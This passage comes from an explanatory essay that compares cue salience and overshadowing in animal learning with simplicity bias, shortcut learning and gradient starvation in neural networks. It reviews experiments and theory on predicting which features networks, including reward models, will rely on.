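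The forecast was right, but the experimenters had chosen the light to be the leading cue, and they trained no fish on the magnetic field alone. The magnetic field also had an effect that could not have been predicted from its salience. Fish trained with the light and the stronger of two magnetic fields took 10.6 sessions on average to learn, compared with 6.9 for fish trained with only the light. With about five fish in each group, the difference was barely statistically significant. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a second cue makes total associative strength rise faster, so it should never slow learning.

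Data from Alcalá and colleagues allow a closer comparison. Their first experiment had no practice stage, and the signs stayed on screen for one, three or nine seconds before participants could respond. The second experiment had the practice stage described above. The average ratings for cues that had predicted a shock were as follows:

| Group | Colour trained alone | Character trained alone | Colour trained in compound | Character trained in compound |
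|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 92 | 74 | 82 | 53 |
| 3 seconds | 81 | 67 | 67 | 56 |
| 9 seconds | 84 | 83 | 65 | 65 |
| Practice: colour relevant | 92 | 76 | 85 | 54 |
| Practice: both relevant | 92 | 81 | 66 | 59 |
| Practice: character relevant | 90 | 78 | 61 | 72 |

In the first three rows, ratings of cues trained alone are a good guide to the compound. The gap between colour and character goes from 18 points to 15 to 1 for cues trained alone, and from 29 to 10 to nothing for cues from the compound. (The gap of 10 was not statistically reliable.)

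A cue's strength poorly predicts how much less people learn about it when another cue is present. Across all 99 participants in that experiment, overshadowing lowered scores by 14.5 points for colours and 16.3 for characters, although people found colours easier to learn. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts a larger loss for the less salient cue.

In the last row, the forecast gets even the order of the two cues wrong. People still rated the colour higher when each cue had been alone, but in the compound they rated the character 11 points higher, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.059$). Practice seems to have changed what people attended to when they had a choice, which training on single cues doesn't give them. The comparison is also easier than a real forecast would be, because the same people learned the single cues and the compounds in the same session.

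People's reports of what they attended to don't reliably predict what they learned either. In the one-second group, 21 of 32 participants said they had used both colour and character, even though the group's ratings depended much more on colour.

Sosa and Treviño also argue that if salience changes as soon as an animal starts learning, a learning curve reflects both the cue's initial salience and the salience it has gained during learning. They suggest measuring the response after one pairing of a new cue with an outcome, but admit that a single data point per animal gives little statistical power.

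A forecast from one trial would also have a problem, because part of what looks like competition between cues may have nothing to do with salience. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts no overshadowing on the first trial, since no cue has yet reduced the prediction error. But James and Wagner found that after a single pairing of a two-cue compound with shock, rats responded less to either cue alone than to the compound. This may be because a cue alone is too unlike what the rat experienced.

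### Measuring or setting the neural response

An experimenter could measure a cue's strength without relying on learning, by recording how strongly the brain responds to the cue before the animal has learned what it predicts. *Cortical recruitment determines learning dynamics and strategy* (Ceballo, Bourg and colleagues, 2019) used three short sounds of equal average loudness. Six mice detected all three equally well as the experimenters lowered the volume. But in recordings of 15,511 auditory cortex neurons in mice that were only listening, one sound produced at most half as much activity as either of the others.

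The experimenters then rewarded mice for licking after one sound but not after another. Mice quickly learned to lick but took much longer to learn when to hold back, so the speed of learning depended mainly on the unrewarded sound. In all five pairs of sounds tested, with 72 mice in total, mice needed more trials to get from 20% to 80% of their best performance when the unrewarded sound was the one that produced less cortical activity. The experimenters estimated the probability of five such results by chance at about 3%. But the number of trials that mice needed to reach 20% varied greatly between animals and showed no systematic effect of cortical activity.

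For a stronger test, Ceballo and colleagues controlled the neural response directly. They used mice with neurons that fire when light reaches them, and projected spots of light onto the auditory cortex as cues. One spot appeared on every trial, along with a second spot on rewarded trials or a third on unrewarded trials. The rewarded spot had twice the diameter of the others in some mice, and the unrewarded spot did in the rest. The larger spots produced about 69% more activity.

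The experiment tested whether a mouse would lick when it received only the common spot, which had appeared on every trial, rewarded or not. The Rescorla-Wagner rule shows why the size of the other spots should matter. In this example, the larger spot has a salience of 2 and the other two have a salience of 1, with $\lambda$ at 100 and the same $\beta$ on every trial.

| Larger spot | Rewarded spot | Common spot | Unrewarded spot |
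|---|---|---|---|
| On unrewarded trials | 60 | 40 | −40 |
| On rewarded trials | 80 | 20 | −20 |

In both rows the rewarded pair adds up to 100 and the unrewarded pair to 0, so the mice should solve the task equally well. A difference would appear only when the common spot was tested alone. The experimenters' model, a more elaborate version of the rule, predicted licking in the first row and none in the second. In the experiment, the six mice with the larger unrewarded spot licked in response to the common spot on 84% of tests, and the seven with the larger rewarded spot did so on 2%.

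This is the best answer to the circularity objection so far. The experimenters set the difference in activity before training, the model's prediction could have failed, and the result was clear. Learning speed doesn't explain the result, since both groups took a similar number of trials to learn.

The method applies to fewer cases than the result suggests. All the cues acted on the auditory cortex, so the experiment can't compare a sound with a light. A response recorded before training also can't depend on whether food or shock will follow, so it couldn't have predicted what Foree and LoLordo's pigeons learned, which did depend on that. Ceballo and colleagues also note that mouse pups' calls are extremely salient to mothers but produce little activity in the cortex. They suggest that strong existing connections could make up for the weak response. If so, a forecaster would have to measure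 those connections too.

### Training a classifier on past experiments

Another approach is to predict overshadowing with a statistical model instead of a theory of salience. In a student thesis at Georgia Tech, Amirali used data from four of Herrera and colleagues' experiments on people to train and test a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The model learned from 70% of the participants and then classified the rest as showing overshadowing or not. For the spatial experiments, it classified 68 of 72 people correctly (94.4%).

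Only 10 of those 72 people counted as showing overshadowing, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 86%. The labels also made the task easier. A person counted as overshadowed only if they were in a group with a small or medium landmark close to the goal and scored below the control group's average. The model was given the landmark's size and closeness, so it could rule out everyone in the other groups without learning anything about how people learn. Within the remaining groups, the label is weak evidence of overshadowing, since many people in the control group would also score below that average.

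When Amirali instead labelled people by whether their test score was below the median for their experiment, which split the 72 people evenly between the two classes, accuracy dropped to 61.1%. The most important input by far was how long people had taken to find the goal during training, which nobody could know in advance.

The model for the timing experiment classified eight of nine people correctly, but its inputs included people's responses to the cues that defined the label. A model for all four experiments scored 92.5%, compared with 82.5% for always answering "no", but its inputs included the test scores themselves. In every case, the people in the test set came from the same experiments as those in the training set. A forecast would have to predict the results of an experiment left out of the model's training data, use only what the experimenter knew before participants were trained,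 and still do better than always giving the more common answer.

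## Which features do neural networks find easy?

Neural networks are easier to experiment on than pigeons. A network has no history except its training, and an experimenter can combine features in the training data in any way and easily train a hundred more copies. But it is hard to say what makes a feature easy. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, complained that the notion of simplicity "remains vague". Researchers have since measured it by the shape of the boundary between classes, what an untrained network already reveals about a feature, how small a network can compute it, and how large it is in the input. These measures often agree, but when they don't, a forecast depends on which one the forecaster uses.

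### Straight boundaries

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces the boundary between two classes needs. If a feature is a single number, with all the positive examples above zero and all the negative ones below, one cut separates them and the feature is linear. In a "slab" feature, the two classes alternate along the number line. Five slabs take four cuts to separate, so a five-slab feature is more complex than a linear one, even if it predicts the label just as well.

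In one experiment, each example had 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs. Any one feature was enough to classify every example correctly. After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label and leaves the other features unchanged. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once made no difference. A network trained with 249 slab features still used only the linear one. When Shah and colleagues removed the easier linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and classified everything correctly.

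They then made the linear feature right only 95% of the time and combined it with seven-slab features that were always right. Six networks of different sizes reached 94% to 95% accuracy on new examples, about what the linear feature alone allows. On the training examples the networks scored between 98% and 99.9%, so they had evidently fitted most of the exceptions to the linear feature, but in some way that didn't help on new examples.

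Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and a lot of noise. Training builds up the weights on the linear feature and hardly moves those on the slab feature from their random starting values. This holds even if the two classes lie much closer together on the linear feature than on the slab feature.

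A more realistic test joined pairs of images. A handwritten zero always came with a photograph of a car, and a handwritten one with a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed examples solved the problem.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that do use the photographs in this task, by treating the largest components of a network's weights as its most important features. Networks given this task therefore don't always ignore the photographs completely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that the early demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general,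 rigorous definition of a feature. Features are easy to tell apart in joined images, but rarely in ordinary data.

### What an untrained network already reveals

A network with random weights still transforms its input, and some features are easier to recover from the result than others. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured this by showing images to untrained networks and training a linear classifier to read off a feature from the activity in the upper layers. Each image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In both network designs they tried, colour was the easiest to read off, followed by shape and then texture.

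They then trained networks on data in which two of these features predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented colour more clearly than shape when given those two, and shape more clearly than texture. The other feature was sometimes even harder to decode from the network than before training. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that analysing an untrained network could help predict, with little computation, which features a trained one might use.

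This is close to the kind of forecast a developer would want, because the measurement comes before the outcome and predictivity can't explain the result. But the test was small. It covered two pairs of features and predicted only which feature in each pair would prevail. It also measured what the trained networks represented, and a network can represent a feature that has no effect on its output.

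A second experiment directly measured how much a network relied on each of two features. Each input was a string of 32 bits. The first half carried an easy feature with a linear relation to the label, and the second half carried a hard one that required an "exclusive or", a comparison in which no single bit predicts the label by itself. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature was right 80% of the time and the hard one 90%. The training set had only 256 examples, and later work on dataset size suggests that this may matter a good deal.

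### Short descriptions and large regions of weight space

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple objects from three classes. Each class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so a network could label every training image correctly by using any one of these four features. The researchers then tested the networks on images that mixed the features, such as an object with the colour of one class and the shape of another. Each network's answers showed which feature it was using. The method works for any number of features, as long as the experimenter can produce the mixed images.

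Scimeca and colleagues found that a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all relied on colour far more than on any other feature. The fully connected network and the transformer used colour almost exclusively, while the convolutional network also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking was much the same across ten runs with different random starting weights. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied most on size.

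To explain the order, they used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Nobody can compute this in general, so they measured a substitute, the number of parameters a convolutional network needed to label its training images with less than 1% error. To find this number, they trained networks of various widths on one feature at a time.

| Feature | Parameters needed | Order when trained together | Order by basin size |
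|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The number of parameters puts the four features in the right order. According to the theory that Scimeca and colleagues borrow, this is because simple functions take up far more of the space of possible weights. If someone picked a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function $f$ would be at most about

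$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the function's complexity and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The upper limit therefore falls exponentially as complexity grows. Gradient descent doesn't pick weights at random, so the argument requires that it land more often in the larger regions.

The last column of the table comes from a check on this. Scimeca and colleagues disturbed the weights of a network that relied on one feature, then retrained it, to see how large a disturbance made it switch to another feature. They call the region of weight space where it doesn't switch the basin of attraction. Colour had the largest basin and orientation the smallest, but shape's was larger than size's, the reverse of their order in training. If the amount of weight space explains which feature wins, that reversal still has to be explained.

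Scimeca and colleagues also tried photographs of faces, with labels that matched ethnicity, gender and age equally well. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of the three accounted for all of the networks' accuracy, so they suspect that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled. A forecaster can rank the candidate features correctly and still miss the one that matters because it wasn't among the candidates.

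### Large features and nested features

The features in all of these experiments differed in kind, as colour differs from shape, so it's hard to say which property made one easier than the other. Hermann and colleagues instead took two features of the same kind and changed how each appeared in the input.

Each example starts with two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature, which the network is supposed to use. Each number varies around a positive average in positive examples and around the negative of that average in negative examples. The further these averages are from zero, the less the classes overlap and the more predictive the feature is. Averages of ±1.28, with a standard deviation of 1, give the core feature its predictivity of 0.9. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

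The network never receives these two numbers. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of equal length and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature is amplified. Increasing $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without changing how often it is right. Hermann and colleagues varied the ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ from 1 to 64.

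Reliance is measured by testing each trained network on an even grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$. On half of these, the two features point to different labels. A network that always follows the shortcut in these conflicts has a reliance of 1, one that always follows the core feature has −1, and one that follows the shortcut in 80% of them has 0.6. As before, shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier.

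The subtraction matters a lot here. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut, because the features are correlated and the core feature already contains much of the shortcut's information. If the shortcut's predictivity were about 0.78, the best classifier would ignore it, even though the shortcut would still be right far more often than chance.

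Hermann and colleagues found that networks relied more on the amplified feature when the two were equally predictive. They also report that, with enough amplification, networks can prefer the shortcut even when it is less predictive. A positive bias alone doesn't establish such a preference. With a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the best classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a network that used both features equally would have a bias of 0.67. The slab and bit-string experiments show more directly that a network can rely mainly on the less predictive feature.

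Next they varied the network while keeping the amplification ratio at 64 and the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85. Deeper networks had a larger bias. In another comparison, where both features were equally predictive and the ratio was 32, networks with nonlinear units had a larger bias than a linear network of the same size. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a clear bias, while linear networks showed little.

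The toy reward model was also linear, but the scales of correctness and length determined how much it relied on each, because the two never conflicted in its training pairs. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the features often conflict, so a linear model can offset a feature's larger scale with a smaller weight. With enough training, it ends up close to the best classifier whatever the scale.

### What the theory says about the trade-off

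Hermann and colleagues support these findings with a calculation for very wide two-layer networks. Training such a network is roughly equivalent to using a fixed formula, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. The prediction for a new input then depends on the label of each training example and how similar that example is to the new input. The calculation measures how much the learned function changes shape when one feature becomes slightly larger.

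In a linear network, changing a feature's size makes the function's output larger or smaller overall but doesn't alter its shape, so the network has no bias towards either feature. In a network with ReLU units, a common type that passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, the shape does change. With $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the amplification of the two features and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for their average values in positive examples, the direction of the bias is given by

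$$\text{sign}\big[(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2)\big]$$

The network leans towards the more available feature if the result is positive and towards the less available one if it is negative. This means it leans towards the feature with the larger product of amplification and average value, which is always the more amplified one if the features are equally predictive.

For example, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.7 has an average of about 0.52, compared with 1.28 for the core feature. If the shortcut is twice as large as the core feature in the input, its product is 1.05 against the core feature's 1.28, and the network relies more on the core feature. If it is three times as large, its product rises to 1.57, and the network relies more on the shortcut. The two products are equal when the shortcut is about 2.4 times as large.

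Real networks may not follow this rule, because the calculation rests on several approximations, including a simplified kernel and examples that vary little within each class. It gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The difference between the two features first appears in the ninth derivative, so it could be tiny for small changes in scale. The rule also has no term for the correlation between the features, although that correlation strongly affects how much a good classifier should use the shortcut.

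### From vectors to bird photographs

Hermann and colleagues also varied nesting, the number of layers of nonlinear transformation that separate a feature from the input. They passed the core feature through a random network before adding it to the input, so a model had to undo several steps to recover it. When both features were equally amplified, networks preferred the one with less nesting.

In images, amplification meant the area a feature covered. Each image contained a circle and a square, and each object's colour carried one of the two features. The network's bias towards the circle increased as the circle grew, up to five times its original area. At four times the original area, the bias remained even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

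They next used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The kind of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the experimenters varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy fell steeply on test images where bird and background disagreed, much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Photographs of celebrities gave a similar result, with "attractive" as the core label and smiling as the other feature.

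From this, Hermann and colleagues concluded that the background was more available than the bird, because predictivity couldn't account for the result. On its own, that reasoning is circular, like inferring a cue's salience from the fact that an animal learned about it. So they also changed the background's availability. Networks classified conflicting images by the bird more often when the training images had larger birds, had pieces of the background removed, or had a grey background instead of a coloured one. Blurring the background or covering it with noise had a similar effect. They trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change.

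This is good evidence that size and clarity affect which feature a network uses. But the effects of availability and predictiveness are harder to separate in photographs than in the artificial vectors. A background with most of its pieces missing may no longer show whether it is land or water, which would make it less predictive as well as less available.

### When the measures disagree

Paren's *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews many of these definitions and suggests that they are probably highly correlated except in carefully constructed cases. Those cases are still useful because they show which measure fails.

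Parity rules have short descriptions, but networks find them hard to learn. Suppose the label for a 16-bit string is 1 if eight chosen positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. There are 12,870 ways to choose the positions, so specifying the rule takes fewer than 14 bits once someone knows that it is a parity. But knowing seven of the eight relevant bits gives no information about the label, so a linear classifier can't read it off the input. Description length alone would therefore wrongly predict that networks learn parity easily. Counting the parameters of networks that have learned the feature, as Scimeca and colleagues did, is safer because it reflects some of the difficulty of learning.

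A feature's size can also conflict with its simplicity. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) adds a pixel that also predicts the label to images of handwritten digits. A single pixel is about as simple as a visual feature can be. Yet the proposed explanation for the results with a faint pixel is that the digit is the more dominant feature, so the simplicity bias of ordinary gradient descent helps the network. When the pixel is bright, the same bias makes the network rely on it. Muon, a newer training method that learns features more evenly, does worse than ordinary gradient descent when the pixel is faint and better when it is bright. A ranking of features therefore depends on the training method as well as on the data and the network's design.

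Shah and colleagues proved that a network can favor a linear feature over a slab feature even when the linear feature separates the classes by a smaller distance. Hermann and colleagues showed that amplifying a feature helps make a network favor it over another of the same kind. Neither result establishes how much larger than a faint linear feature a slab feature would have to be for a network to favor it.

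### How more data can change the winner

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that no ranking holds at every size of dataset. They compare a network to someone who has to send a list of labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule for predicting the labels and then corrects its errors. A simple rule is cheap to describe but needs more corrections, and the cost of corrections grows with every example. The complex rule becomes the cheaper choice once the number of examples exceeds

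$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

where $L$ is the cost of describing a rule and $D$ is the average cost of corrections per example. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits per example, while a more accurate rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.02. The shortcut is cheaper up to 5,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits whose colour and shape both predicted the label. To estimate how hard each feature was to learn, they shuffled all the others and measured how quickly a network learned the remaining one as they gave it more examples. This is much like training an animal on each cue alone. They used these estimates to predict the dataset size at which networks would switch from one feature to another, then trained networks on the full data to see when they switched. The predicted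 and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments. A forecast based only on how well each feature predicted the label would have picked the same feature at every dataset size.

The one systematic difference was that the switch is abrupt in the theory, whereas the networks shifted gradually and used both features for a while. Each candidate rule also used a separate feature, and Marty and colleagues warn that features in real tasks overlap and interact.

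Sometimes the developer wants the network to use the simpler feature. In a second set of experiments, the images carried a small watermark that predicted the label well, but only for a network that had learned many different watermark patterns. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit, but with more data they switched to the watermarks, which would be useless in a new setting. Simplicity bias had kept the networks from relying on this complicated shortcut when they had less data.

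The same reasoning may explain why Shah and colleagues' networks never learned the reliable slabs. Their unreliable linear feature was uninformative for about 10% of the examples and perfect for the rest, so learning the slabs saves about a tenth of a bit per example, compared with a whole bit when there is no linear feature. On Marty and colleagues' account, a network would then need roughly ten times as many examples to learn the slabs when the linear feature is present. A sample large enough to learn the slabs alone could easily have been too small to learn them alongside the linear feature.

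### Transformers

Most of the networks discussed so far were fully connected or convolutional, but reward models are usually transformers. Researchers often measure simplicity in transformers by average sensitivity, which is how much the output is likely to change when one token (a word or part of a word) changes. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that transformers learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, and that they struggle with parity, where changing any relevant bit changes the answer. Because average sensitivity has drawbacks, the paper proposes measuring the effect of disturbing the whole input at once.

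*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that deep transformers typically learn rules that depend on few parts of the input before rules that depend on many. It also reports that larger networks often show a simplicity bias even though they can represent far more complex functions, so there's no reason to assume that a larger model will be free of this bias.

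A bias towards insensitive functions can make a transformer miss the true rule even when there is no separate shortcut. *Trapped by simplicity*, a 2026 paper on learning from noisy features, studies labels that depend on a few input bits when the transformer sees a corrupted copy of the input. The best prediction from the corrupted bits is usually less sensitive than the true rule, so a transformer that minimises its training error tends to learn the less sensitive rule instead of the true one.

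Paren compared small transformers with fully connected networks on parity features. Longer bit strings made a feature harder, and random label errors made it less predictive. The transformers coped better with label errors but worse with long strings. They also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to either.

In one of Paren's experiments, a feature with an eight-bit string predicted correctly 85% of the time, while the length and predictivity of a second feature varied. With at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network always learned to use the more predictive feature, even when it was harder to learn. This fits Marty and colleagues' argument that enough data can overcome a difference in how easy features are to learn.

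The networks did much worse when five weak features, each right 60% of the time, accompanied a strong one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, they failed to use the strong feature if it was ten or more bits long, although both kinds of network had learned a 16-bit parity from as many examples when it was alone. Irrelevant input bits may explain this better than overshadowing does. Longer weak features add more of these bits, which makes the relevant ones harder to find. If the networks had failed to learn the strong feature because the weak ones were so easy, the easiest weak features, which were two bits long, should have done the most harm. With those, however, the networks failed only when the strong feature had 14 or more bits.

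Fresh examples throughout training helped the fully connected networks but often made the transformers worse. Paren also saw transformers do worse with more data when they were trained on a single parity for a fixed number of steps. These transformers did best with 8,000 examples and failed with 80,000, because they fitted the larger set too slowly. With more training steps, a larger dataset again let them learn longer parities. Marty and colleagues' prediction about dataset size therefore holds only if training lasts long enough for the network to learn the complex feature.

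### Networks that don't start from scratch

These transformers started from random weights, whereas a reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites evidence that the bias exists in language models too. It also argues that the bias depends on design choices, above all on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. A ranking found in one kind of network therefore may not hold in another.

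Pre-training could also change the ranking. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model in effect already contains part of the description of some complex features, so it could adopt them with less new data, but they did not test this. Hermann and colleagues tested a pre-trained image network on Waterbirds, training only a new final layer. The network still responded to changes in the background, though they report that pre-training helped and may alter which features are available.

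For a pre-trained model, the equivalent of Hermann and Lampinen's measurement is to read features from the model just before fine-tuning, which is how researchers measure extractability. A feature that is hard to read from a network with random weights, such as whether a sentence is polite, may be easy to read from a language model trained on billions of sentences.

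## Do animals and networks choose between cues by the same learning rule?

A one-layer network trained in the simplest standard way follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule exactly. In this case, salience has a definite meaning in the network, and we can calculate how long a salient but unreliable cue should influence the network more than a faint, reliable one. Larger networks depart from the rule, and animals probably do too.

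### How gradient descent produces the Rescorla-Wagner rule

For a single unit that adds up its inputs, feature $i$ has a value $x_i$, which is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. It also has a strength $s_i$, which is the size of its signal in the input, and a weight $w_i$, which training can change. The unit outputs $\sum w_i s_i x_i$. When the feature is present, it adds $V_i = w_i s_i$ to the output, so $V_i$ corresponds to associative strength.

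Let $\lambda$ be the correct output. Gradient descent on half the squared error changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, s_i x_i\big(\lambda - \textstyle\sum V\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the sum covers the features that are present. Multiplying both sides by $s_i$ gives the change in associative strength:

$$\Delta V_i = \eta\, s_i^2 x_i\big(\lambda - \textstyle\sum V\big)$$

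This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with $\alpha\beta = \eta s^2$. The signal strength $s$ is squared because a stronger signal makes the weight change faster and also multiplies the weight. A feature four times as strong is therefore learned 16 times as fast.

Repeating a feature has a smaller effect than enlarging it, though Hermann and colleagues count both as amplification. If four separate inputs carry identical copies of a feature, each copy gains as much as a single one would, so the feature is learned only four times as fast.

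Gershman points out that engineers call this the least-mean-squares or Widrow-Hoff rule. He also explains that if the learning rate shrinks over time in a suitable way, the rule converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of strengths that makes the observed outcomes most probable. The rule therefore gives good estimates in the long run, provided the data single out one set of strengths.

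The match with the animal rule is exact only if $\beta$ is the same on rewarded and unrewarded trials. Rescorla and Wagner allowed a smaller $\beta$ on unrewarded trials, and matching that would require giving unrewarded examples less weight in the loss.

### How long an unreliable cue stays ahead

Suppose half of all trials are rewarded. Cue B is present on all the rewarded trials and no others, while cue A is present on 80% of the rewarded trials and 20% of the unrewarded ones. Let $\alpha\beta$ be 0.5 for A and 0.02 for B, which in the network would mean that A's signal is five times as strong as B's.

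There are four kinds of trial. On 40% of trials both cues appear and reward follows, on 10% B appears alone and reward follows, on 10% A appears alone without reward, and on the remaining 40% nothing happens. With $\lambda$ at 100, averaging the rule over these trials gives the expected changes:

$$\Delta V_A = 0.5\,(40 - 0.5V_A - 0.4V_B), \qquad \Delta V_B = 0.02\,(50 - 0.4V_A - 0.5V_B)$$

If both cues start at zero, their expected strengths are:

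| Trial | Cue A (salient, less reliable) | Cue B (faint, always right) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 6 |
| 100 | 56 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 97 |

A's strength first climbs towards 80, the value it would approach on average if it were the only cue, because reward follows it 80% of the time. It reaches about 74 around trial 15, then declines as B slowly accounts for more of the prediction. B becomes stronger than A at about trial 162. From then on A's strength halves roughly every 200 trials and eventually falls to zero. B alone then predicts every trial correctly, so there is no error left to change either cue's strength.

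These are averages over many learners with different trial orders. A single learner's value for A would fluctuate a lot, because one unrewarded trial with A alone halves it.

I would have guessed that A's salience mainly determines how long A stays ahead, but it hardly matters here.

Halving A's learning rate would bring B's takeover forward only from trial 162 to trial 160, whereas halving B's would delay it until about trial 325. When one cue is much easier than the other, the timing of the takeover depends mainly on how easy the harder cue is to learn. A forecaster who measured only how easy a shortcut is would therefore miss the most important factor here, the difficulty of the intended feature.

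If the cues were redundant, with A also appearing on every rewarded trial and no others, the two cues would instead settle at 96 and 4. In this linear learner, then, salience determines the lasting outcome only if the cues are redundant or training stops early.

### When a linear learner can memorise the exceptions

That conclusion assumes the learner has only the two cues to work with. Real inputs contain many other features, some of which will happen to identify individual training examples.

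Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied a linear classifier with one intended feature, one shortcut and a varying number of noise features. The shortcut was five times as large as the intended feature and agreed with the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples. As the number of noise features grew, the classifier could fit the roughly 100 exceptions using accidental patterns in the noise. It then classified everything else by the shortcut, and did badly on new data in which the shortcut was uninformative.

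The size of the shortcut affects which classifier training chooses among those that fit the data. With the logistic loss, which reward models also use, gradient descent on perfectly separable data moves towards the classifier that gets every example right by a fixed margin with the smallest total of squared weights. A feature of size $s$ needs a weight of $V/s$ to contribute $V$ to the output, so it adds $V^2/s^2$ to that total. A feature five times as large therefore adds only one twenty-fifth as much for the same contribution. The same square appeared in the learning rate, but here more training doesn't remove its effect.

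Whitening removes the preference for large features. It rescales the data and removes correlations so that every direction has the same variance. When Holstege and colleagues whitened the data before training, the classifier was almost perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples, and it was still much better than the ordinary classifier when there were more.

Exceptions therefore reduce a learner's reliance on a shortcut only if the learner has to account for them with a feature that also works on other examples. Shah and colleagues' networks may similarly not have needed such a feature, since they fitted most of the exceptions to their linear feature without improving on new examples.

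### Gradient starvation

Machine-learning researchers call competition over a shared error *gradient starvation*. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which considered a class where every example contains one feature and only some also contain a second. The network soon classifies the examples correctly using the common feature, and then learns the rarer one very slowly.

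Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea from common features to strong ones. They studied cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is the same as logistic loss when there are two classes. With this loss, each example changes the weights in proportion to $1-P$, where $P$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. This factor starts at 0.5. It falls to about 0.05 once an easy feature has raised the network's score for the correct answer to 3, and to 0.007 at a score of 5. At that point, the network learns a harder feature in the same example about 75 times more slowly than at the start.

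In Pezeshki and colleagues' formal definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. This closely resembles what Mackintosh found when he varied the intensity of lights and sounds. Pezeshki's group proved that starvation happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, using a simplified model of a very wide network. But their "strength" depends both on a feature's size and on how consistently it appears across the examples. Hermann and colleagues criticized this notion of strength for mixing availability with predictivity. Because of that mixing, a forecaster can't use the theorem to work out how much each contributes.

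Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the error reaches zero when the cues together predict the reward correctly, and becomes negative when they predict too much. This is why rewarding two fully trained cues together weakens both, an effect called overexpectation. The logistic error gets smaller but never reaches zero or changes sign, so a correct answer never weakens the features that produced it, however confident the network already is. A network trained with this loss alone therefore shouldn't show overexpectation.

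The other difference is in which features compete. A linear or very wide network trained with squared error learns along separate directions, each a mixture of features, and its pace in one direction doesn't depend on the others. With cross-entropy, progress in one direction slows learning in the others.

In a small demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two curved groups of points. When a straight line couldn't separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network ignored the vertical coordinate almost completely. Neither longer training nor several common changes to the training method changed this.

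Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy for shortcut learning, penalizes large outputs instead of large weights. This keeps the network from becoming so confident about an example that it stops learning from it. One experiment used images of digits whose colour predicted the label well during training but pointed to the wrong label 90% of the time in the test. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test images right, compared with 68.4% for a network trained with the penalty and 73.0% for one trained on grey digits.

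The network trained with the penalty still learned about colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, both networks scored 9.4%. But only the ordinary network was completely confident in these answers. In the penalised network, the shape of the digit could therefore outweigh the colour when both were present. The researchers used the test conditions to choose the size of the penalty, so a developer who didn't know about the shortcut might not achieve the same improvement.

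### When the shortcut never goes away

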